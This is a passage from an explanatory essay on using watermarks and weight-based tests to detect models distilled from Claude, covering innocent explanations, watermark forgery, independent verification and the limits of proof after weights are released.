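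Researchers have tried to make this kind of comparison more rigorous. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses only the student's weights to choose the most likely teacher from a list of candidates. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looks for behavior that a student inherited from a particular teacher on the task it copied. Neither needs a watermark, but picking the most likely candidate doesn't prove that the student trained on its outputs, since the real teacher may not be on the list. Sander and colleagues found that existing methods for unmarked text worked only when the provider had the student's weights and the exact text the student was trained on.

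A watermark gives better evidence than style, but it also has innocent explanations. Claude's watermark is the same for every customer, and customers will publish a great deal of marked text. A developer who trains on web pages will collect some marked text, as will one who pays people to write examples if those people secretly use Claude. A positive test shows that marked text reached the student, but not that the developer queried the provider or broke a contract. A strong signal is some evidence of deliberate copying, since marked text collected by accident would usually be a small share of the training data, but the signal's strength also depends on how the developer trained the model.

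A separate key for suspected distillers would solve much of this problem, because text published by other customers wouldn't contain that key's mark. But the watermark could then be used to trace text to a group of customers, and Anthropic promises that its watermark can't identify a person or organization.

Someone could also forge the evidence. *DITTO* (2025) shows that an attacker can learn a watermark from a student model that inherited it, then make an unrelated model produce text with the same watermark. A provider should therefore want other evidence too, such as logs showing that the accused company collected the provider's text.

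Outsiders would also have to trust the test. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people can't test for Claude's watermark because laboratories tightly control their detectors and keys. An independent examiner could run the test without publishing the key. The provider would have to commit to one key beforehand, because if it tried 1,000 keys, it could expect one to reach a p-value of 0.001 by chance.

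### After a copy's weights are public

Publishing a student's weights makes the student easier to trace. The provider can examine the student's probabilities directly, and the developer can't block the provider's queries or limit their number. In *TextSeal* (2026), a test of this kind on between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens gave a p-value of about $10^{-110}$. The developer also can't hide the mark by neutralizing it as the model generates text, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without that step.

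A test that uses a student's weights can also detect a watermark that no longer appears in the student's text. The further training defeated Chang and colleagues' own test, but a test using the weights still found the watermark afterward in at least 82% of students, at a false alarm rate of 1%. That test used the exact traces the students had trained on, which a provider would have only if it could identify the distiller's traffic in its logs.

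Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in mid-August 2026, and only for future models, which was too late for nearly all of the distillation the company has reported. The watermark wouldn't link a model trained on earlier Claude text back to Claude, even if a laboratory published that model tomorrow.

Even conclusive proof of copying can't undo the release of a model's weights. People who have downloaded the model can keep running it and can train new models from it. Those new models may inherit the mark even though their developers never used the teacher. The provider can still use the proof against the copied model's developer, in court or to support sanctions, but neither would remove a dangerous ability from a model that anyone can already download.
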